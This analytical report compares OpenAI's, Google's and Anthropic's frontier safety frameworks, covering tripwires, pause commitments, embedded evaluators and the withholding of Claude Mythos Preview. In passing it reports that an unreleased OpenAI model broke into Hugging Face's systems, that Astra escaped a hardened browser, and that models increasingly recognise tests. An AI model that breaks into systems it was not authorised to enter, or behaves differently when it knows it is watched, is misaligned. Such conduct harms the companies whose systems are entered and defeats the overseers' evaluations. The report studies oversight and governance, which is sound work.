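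OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each dangerous capability. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties in California and the EU, but OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

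Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on "critical capability levels". In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for weapons of mass destruction and for a model's ability to get around basic oversight.

| | OpenAI (April 2025 version) | Google (April 2026 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities named | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, evading oversight |
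| Who decides | An internal advisory group makes the finding and the chief executive or a delegate has the final say; the board can overrule | An internal "governance function" |
| What must follow | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | No external release until the remaining risk is acceptable; adequate security for the weights |
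| If a rival's safeguards are weaker | OpenAI may lower its own, within limits | Google may count this when judging whether the risk is acceptable |

OpenAI's and Google's frameworks differ most in how they treat unreleased models. If an OpenAI model reaches the Critical level, the company is supposed to stop work on it until it has decided what would make that work safe. If a Google model becomes dangerous in the hands of criminals, Google can keep training it and using it internally as long as its weights are secure enough. A late release would therefore be the main visible sign of trouble at Google, while trouble at OpenAI could show up earlier as a halt in training.

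Google also sets "alert thresholds" some way below its critical levels. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too low, but outsiders can't compare alerts over time unless they know what the threshold was at each alert.

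Both companies allow for what rivals release. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google has no separate procedure for this but treats rivals' models as one factor in its assessment, reasoning that releasing a second dangerous model adds little risk if a similar one is already available with few safeguards.

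Google's reasoning is sound for a single release, but it could cause trouble if every company adopted it, because each could point to the others' models. If two companies both followed OpenAI's rule, neither could use it to fall below the other. Karnofsky accepted that early commitments might need some kind of escape clause, since careful developers could otherwise lose to careless ones. A common standard would reduce the need for such a clause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

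### OpenAI's tripwire goes off

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

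Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but hadn't. Instead it introduced stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and closer monitoring, and paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Whether this counts as the promised halt depends on whether the new controls met a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself judged.

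On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it released the model. The episode took 27 days, but it is hard to say how much of the delay the tripwire caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. But that pause followed a break-in by another unreleased OpenAI model into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Its announcements don't give the date on which Astra would otherwise have come out, so outsiders can't calculate the sales lost to the tripwire. According to the announcements, ongoing monitoring uses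 roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

In the same month, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies had different rules, and one may have been better prepared, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's models were more dangerous.

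### Thresholds written in words

Karnofsky warned in 2024 that the companies' thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation. This mattered little while models failed even easy tests, because they fell below the thresholds on any interpretation, but it matters more once models do well. OpenAI's High level for biology still depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, and Google's level for cyberattacks depends on whether it gives "sufficient" help.

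Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how its developer reads one word, as in Astra's case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, using flaws it had found itself. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Someone could reasonably argue that these results, though impressive, don't cover "many" critical systems. On that reading, Astra might have stayed at the High level, and OpenAI wouldn't have had to restrict its development. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

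Adding numbers to a threshold doesn't always help. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical self-improvement requires a model to produce a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that nobody has defined a generation or said how many months are enough. It adds that even the best-measured trend, the efficiency of pretraining algorithms, is very uncertain. Estimates from the research group Epoch range from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A developer that used 4.5 months as its baseline when the true figure was 14.3 could measure a fivefold speed-up as less than twofold.

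The definition is also met late. In OpenAI's example, a sped-up generation takes four weeks, so after three months, three generations would already have passed. The framework includes an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but someone has to decide when that has happened too.

OpenAI's standard for safeguards, that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is just as open. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't account for the other safeguards that OpenAI places around the model. Whether this is sufficient depends on how many people try and how much harm each success could do, and the framework doesn't set a figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued in 2025 that without a stated level of assurance,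 the document "isn't much of a commitment".

### When a developer "cannot rule out" danger

OpenAI first restricted Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had the dangerous capability, before tests had shown that it did. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can ever rule out such capabilities completely, because better prompting or extra tools may reveal abilities that a test missed. A cautious developer will therefore act on suspicion, which makes its tripwire more like the loose alarm described earlier.

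Suppose testers sort 1,000 models according to how sure they are:

| Testers' verdict | Models | Models with the capability | Chance that a model has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably has it | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Can't rule it out | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |
| Almost certainly lacks it | 700 | 5 | 0.7% |

A developer that restricts only the models in the top row misses 30 dangerous ones. If it also restricts the models in the middle row, it misses five. But the chance that a restricted model is dangerous falls from 70% to 32%, and the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 21 to about 4. The wider rule restricts seven more harmless models for each extra dangerous one it catches. That is probably worthwhile if the danger is a weapon of mass destruction.

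Outsiders lose much less information if the developer tells them which verdict it has reached, as OpenAI did with Astra. On the figures in the table, its 7 August announcement would have justified a 12.5% probability that the model had the capability, and its 1 September announcement would have justified 70%. People who took the first announcement as proof turned out to be right about Astra, but on these figures that inference would usually be wrong.

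As models improve, fewer will land in the bottom row by failing the easy tests. If 500 of those 700 models moved up to the middle row, the developer would be restricting 800 models out of 1,000, about 99 of them dangerous. A model that set off the alarm would then have only about a 12% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% for all models, so the tripwire would work almost like a gate.

### Tests that run out of range

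A test can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. METR measures a model by the length of the software tasks it can complete, where length is the time a task takes skilled people. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the range that METR's tasks could measure, so METR could not tell how far the model's ability went beyond the longest tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that by November METR had built harder tasks, on which public models reached up to 27 hours.

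OpenAI had the same problem when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also concerned that test material had entered the model's training data. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. This removes most of the concern about memorized answers, but 20 flaws is a small sample. If a model succeeded on half of them, its true success rate on flaws of that kind could be between about 30% and 70%.

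Karnofsky proposed preparing for this with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could realistically run within a year or so. For the weapons example, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a disaster in the real world, but no practical test could settle the question, so the developer should arguably assume that it has the capability. OpenAI's expert-led attacks on a real browser and operating system were close to limit evals, and they are much better evidence than a perfect score on a test that had become too easy for the model.

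Harder tests won't reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI let some staff use a model designed for very long tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring access to a limited group. Failures during ordinary use, rather than a tripwire, triggered this delay.

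Models also increasingly recognise tests, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists among the limits on its findings about how the model behaves.

### Who reads the tripwire

Because the frameworks leave so much to judgement, it matters who decides. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The same leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Google's framework doesn't identify the "governance function" that decides whether a risk is acceptable. At both companies, then, the people who judge whether a threshold has been crossed work for the business that would lose sales if it had been.

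Outsiders can't easily tell how well these internal arrangements work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, a month before the Astra alarm. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

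On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

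Even a narrow redaction can remove the evidence readers most need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up, so readers had to take much of the estimate on trust.

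Even so, they were better off than people who relied on a drug company's press release to learn why the FDA had refused a drug, because METR reached its own conclusion and could tell readers that Anthropic had removed some of its best evidence.

A delay in publication could do more damage than a redaction. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first alarm, so an evaluator who agreed to wait a month would have published after the model was on sale. The report could still help customers decide whether to keep using the model, but it couldn't influence OpenAI's decision to release it.

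The agreed scope also affects what readers can infer from a report that raises no concerns. For example, an evaluator who examined only OpenAI's monitoring of its models would have no reason to mention a worrying result on a cyberattack test. Readers could be reassured by the omission only if they knew the evaluator had seen the test.

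## Anthropic's commitment to pause, from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework. In it, the company explicitly committed to pausing work on more capable models if it couldn't protect them properly. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 without ever having paused under it.

### The 2023 policy

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) put into effect on 19 September, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, posed no risk of catastrophe, which the policy defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by a model. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was ASL-2. It could give some information about weapons, but not reliably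 enough to be much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mostly security against theft of the model's weights, had to be ready before Anthropic trained or stored a model at that level. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used it, including Anthropic's own staff. An ASL-3 model could be used only after experts had attacked it with its safeguards on and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

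Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its policy. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic planned to test for the next level every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.) It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that fell just short of triggering them would be tested again by the time its effective compute had grown fourfold, when it would have two-thirds of that amount.

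If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, it would keep training paused until the containment measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, it would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. A pause would therefore have been fairly weak evidence of danger when it began, but much stronger evidence if it continued after the investigation.

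Anthropic didn't follow all of this exactly. In October 2024 it disclosed that its latest round of tests had finished three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and that it hadn't designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

### The escape clauses

The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency. The example was a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI would help to stop. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would explain its case publicly as far as possible. Under a footnote, Anthropic could not treat one of its models as less dangerous just because other companies' models were dangerous too.

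The second version, from October 2024, nearly reversed that footnote. A later revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), contains the broader clause. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. Outsiders would at least learn that Anthropic no longer held to its original standard.

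The second version also changed what counted as a warning. Anthropic had to make the case that a model was well short of each threshold, rather than rely on tests fixed in advance. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

By 2025, Anthropic could first respond to missing safeguards with interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, rather than with a pause. For example, it could block certain answers or switch to a weaker model for certain subjects. If those measures weren't enough, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, though it expected to need this only rarely. It would still pause training of models at least as capable until its security was good enough.

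### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has activated a higher safety level once. On 22 May 2025, it announced ASL-3 protections for its new model Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated on biology. The table shows some of the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time.

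| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in people's plans for acquiring a bioweapon | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% counts as a sign of ASL-3 | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same as for task 1 | 72% | 63.5% |
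| Weapons questions answered better than experts | More than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

The planning trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. That is about 2.5 times as high, below the 2.8 line, so on this trial alone Opus 4 looked acceptable. But each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, and at the extremes of both margins the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

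The trial also could not have shown that Opus 4 was dangerous by Anthropic's own standard, though it could have helped to clear the model. People without the model averaged 25%, so even a score of 100% with it would have been only a fourfold improvement, short of that standard.

The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored above 80% on one of the virology tasks, but did slightly worse on the weapons questions than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but still made mistakes that would have caused many attackers to fail. Everyone in the planning trial, with or without the model, made at least one critical error.

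Anthropic concluded that it could not determine whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The policy required ASL-3 in that case.

Anthropic had decided to use the new safeguards before it had these results. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company chose to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model whether or not the model turned out to need them. It wanted the protections ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to improve them with practice. According to the same report, it might remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

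An outsider could learn little from the activation itself, because Anthropic would have activated ASL-3 for a safe model too. The published test results and Anthropic's decision to release Sonnet 4 under the old protections were more informative.

Anthropic didn't announce any delay to Opus 4, and the safeguards were ready when it launched. Preparing them may have delayed the model, but outsiders have no earlier launch date to compare with. The safeguards were a burden in other ways. Anthropic put more than 100 security controls in place and ran classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. The classifiers used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests.

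The commitment may still have worked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who was advising Anthropic on the policy at the time, believes the company wouldn't have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like it. If the threat of a delay gets safeguards built on time, there is no delay for outsiders to see.

### The change eight days earlier

On 14 May 2025, just over a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to have to meet. ASL-3 already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new wording also excluded all insiders compromised by a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had access to the systems that process model weights or could request it.

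Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a trick that works on the public version than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so protecting against them would not change the risk much. The argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before the deadline.

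Karnofsky later wrote that some people had understood ASL-3 to require protection against technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. He considered such protection unrealistic in the time available. If their reading of the old wording was right, Anthropic might have had to find interim measures or hold Opus 4 back. The launch date was therefore poor evidence that the company had met the standard as it stood at the start of the month.

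Two months before the launch, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before developing models at the level below. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for changing its commitments. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its original promise, since it had only treated Opus 4 *as if* the model had reached ASL-3.

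### What replaced the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, a complete rewrite.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Interim measures first; then withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equal or stronger models | No commitment to pause |
| If rivals are less careful | Loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk | Adopts the strongest safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead |
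| If AI dramatically speeds up AI research | Not yet defined | At least security against state-backed thieves, and probably a written case that the risks are acceptable | Pursue published safety goals |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections regardless of what its rivals did. It moved most of the more demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding safety goals that it intends to meet.

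The main replacement for the pause is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In it, the company estimates the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead. If it did so partly because it judged that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy. Independent review is required only if the models are extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report.

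Anthropic later amended some of this. In April, it stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and it authorized the trust to request outside reviews.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone would not make the world safer, because its rivals would carry on, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks some companies not far behind would see a pause as an opportunity.

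The old policy also required safeguards that Anthropic didn't know how to build. People generally understood its higher levels to require protecting the model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that security in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

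Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But nine months after Opus 4 launched, the evidence was still ambiguous. Despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. More powerful models kept arriving before the studies of older ones had finished. Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that its model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. A company that paused in the grey zone would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

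Karnofsky's last argument is that the promise put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. An expensive delay can discourage a company from running a test, as the earlier calculation showed, and can also affect how it interprets the result.

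Suppose half of the models that a company assesses have crossed a threshold. An impartial assessor correctly declares that 80% of those have crossed it, and wrongly declares the same of 5% of the rest. A model that the assessor clears then has a 17% chance of having crossed. If pressure reduces those rates to 30% and 1%, that chance rises to 41%. A declaration that a model had crossed would be slightly more convincing than before but much rarer, and a clearance would give outsiders little reassurance.

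### Would a pause have been a better signal?

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund initially took a rather negative view of the change. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have pushed others to act. In their view, a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended releasing the model would not get the same reaction.

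The theory of costly signalling supports them, because almost any company can publish a report. But a Risk Report that admits a model is dangerous could frighten customers and help anyone who later sues the company, so a worrying report deserves more weight than a reassuring one.

Karnofsky replies that a pause could be a credible signal in some circumstances but would backfire in others. The leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw, and a company that stops gives up the lead. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He hasn't ruled it out for the future.

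A pause is still informative without the commitment, perhaps more so, because a company that stops when no rule requires it to shows more clearly what it believes. But outsiders can infer less when Anthropic doesn't pause. As long as people trusted the commitment, a new release implied that the model was below the next threshold or that its safeguards were ready. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may release a model even if neither is true, so outsiders have to rely on what it writes in the Risk Report.

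The size of the loss depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the promise. Williams and Freund already doubted that it would ever pause, and the escape clause allowed it not to. They compare three choices. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more information. They prefer the third choice and came to see the change more favourably, partly because no other frontier company explained its decisions in such a structured way.

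They still have reservations because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without publishing similar reports.

### Harsher critics

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise, but argues that it was still breaking a promise people had relied on. He also sees a large difference between the new policy and the old escape clause, which applied only if a rival had reached a threshold first or was about to. Anthropic can now cross a threshold before any rival does, without the safeguards it recommends.

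The critics' best evidence is what Anthropic's employees used to tell people. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the commitment. Oliver Habryka, one of the critics, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move.

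Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and Karnofsky says he expected large changes. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples.

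Habryka criticizes Anthropic for making the promise and benefiting from it. He doesn't think the company should have kept the old policy, which he calls obviously unworkable. Ruben Bloom sees a pattern, because employees reassured him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then pointed to the scaling policy instead after it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky says he never believed in the policy.

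A company's past promises affect how much outsiders can learn from its next one. Mowshowitz now treats Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent. He has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever takes a long pause that significantly hurts its own interests.

### The AI research threshold

Version 3.0 was soon tested. Anthropic had set thresholds for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because such AI could produce dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can evaluate them.

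Under the 2025 policy, a model crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

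The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, would be met if Anthropic observed or projected two years' worth of growth in effective compute in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute for the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year.

Version 3.0 merged the two thresholds into one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. The two differ because researchers could get twice as much done without doubling progress if, for example, they didn't have enough computers to run their experiments.

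That autumn, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording of its prospectus changed. In one version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on 10 November, it stated that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it wasn't certain. These statements are compatible because the system card is about a particular model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

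METR had reached a similar view five days earlier, estimating that the pace had doubled and attributing most of the doubling to AI's help with research. Its measure differs slightly from the threshold's because it covers only tasks with clear goals and uses a baseline that starts in 2024. If progress in 2024 and 2025 was already faster than the 2018–2024 average, twice the 2024–2025 pace would be more than the threshold requires.

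METR also found that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration, which is one of the things these reports are supposed to measure. This is a bad sign, because the reports are the policy's main substitute for a pause. Outsiders learned of the understatement because METR had access to internal data, not because version 3.0 required a review.

In October METR had reviewed another part of the company's risk reporting, on whether its models might work against human interests. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Its best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reassurance will weaken as the models improve, which Anthropic expects to happen quickly.

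Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, but the November declaration didn't oblige it to pause or delay a model. The 2025 policy would have been far more demanding. A projection was enough to cross its AI R&D-5 threshold, and Anthropic would then have needed at least enough security to keep state-backed thieves from stealing its weights. Karnofsky had seen no realistic way to provide that in time without a pause or something close to one. Anthropic would probably have had to stop, use the escape clause or rewrite the policy under pressure.

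Anthropic might also have decided that it hadn't crossed the threshold. Karnofsky had predicted that honesty would be easier without such heavy consequences, and Anthropic declared a major threshold met less than nine months after removing them. This fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because AI research had accelerated, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose important facts.

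A declaration that requires no pause is also weaker evidence, because investors may well be attracted to a company whose AI is speeding up its own research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. METR's estimate is more convincing than Anthropic's declaration because METR wasn't selling shares.

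### Pausing together

Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Such an effort would remove Anthropic's main objection to pausing, but companies that agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

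Even if the suit fails, it gives companies a reason to be careful about what they say to each other. Anthropic's policy may be especially awkward because a public offer to adopt stronger safeguards if competitors do the same could look like an invitation to make a deal. Most of the antitrust experts who answered for *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators. A government-ordered pause would largely avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with its rivals.

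## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer withholds its own model

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic announced that it would keep its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The company thought the model was too good at hacking. For the next nine weeks, only selected organisations could use it.

### What Anthropic found and who got access

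Most software contains flaws that nobody has noticed, and an attacker who finds one first can use it before anyone has written a fix. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model also wrote many exploits (working attacks that use a flaw), often without human guidance.

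In the model's system card, Anthropic compared how well Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, though nearly always through the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly defended company network. The model found no new way to escape a properly configured and updated test environment.

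Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing software flaws before attackers could use them. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software took part. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. No one else could use it, even for ordinary programming, because Anthropic didn't yet have safeguards that would reliably block only the dangerous uses.

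On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Only trusted partners received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without some of the safeguards.

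According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the delay began in February rather than April. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, 15 weeks before Fable 5 came out. But developers always need time to test and finish a model, so the delay was probably shorter than 15 weeks.

### A decision outside the safety framework

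Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Under the policy, it had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, the model acting against human intentions, and automated research. It judged the risk of catastrophe low in each case, and dealt with hacking separately.

The restriction wasn't a tripwire, because Anthropic hadn't said in advance what finding would trigger it. Outsiders couldn't check whether the company was applying its own standard consistently. But they could rule out one innocent explanation, that Anthropic was only following a rule it had come to regret.

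The policy does require Anthropic to explain how a new model changes the risks if it releases one significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed this duty when it gave partners access before the April announcement. Anthropic did say in its launch statement that many partners had been using the model for several weeks. If the argument is right, Anthropic withheld the model from general release, an expensive precaution its policy didn't require, but neglected the much easier step of publishing the required explanation.

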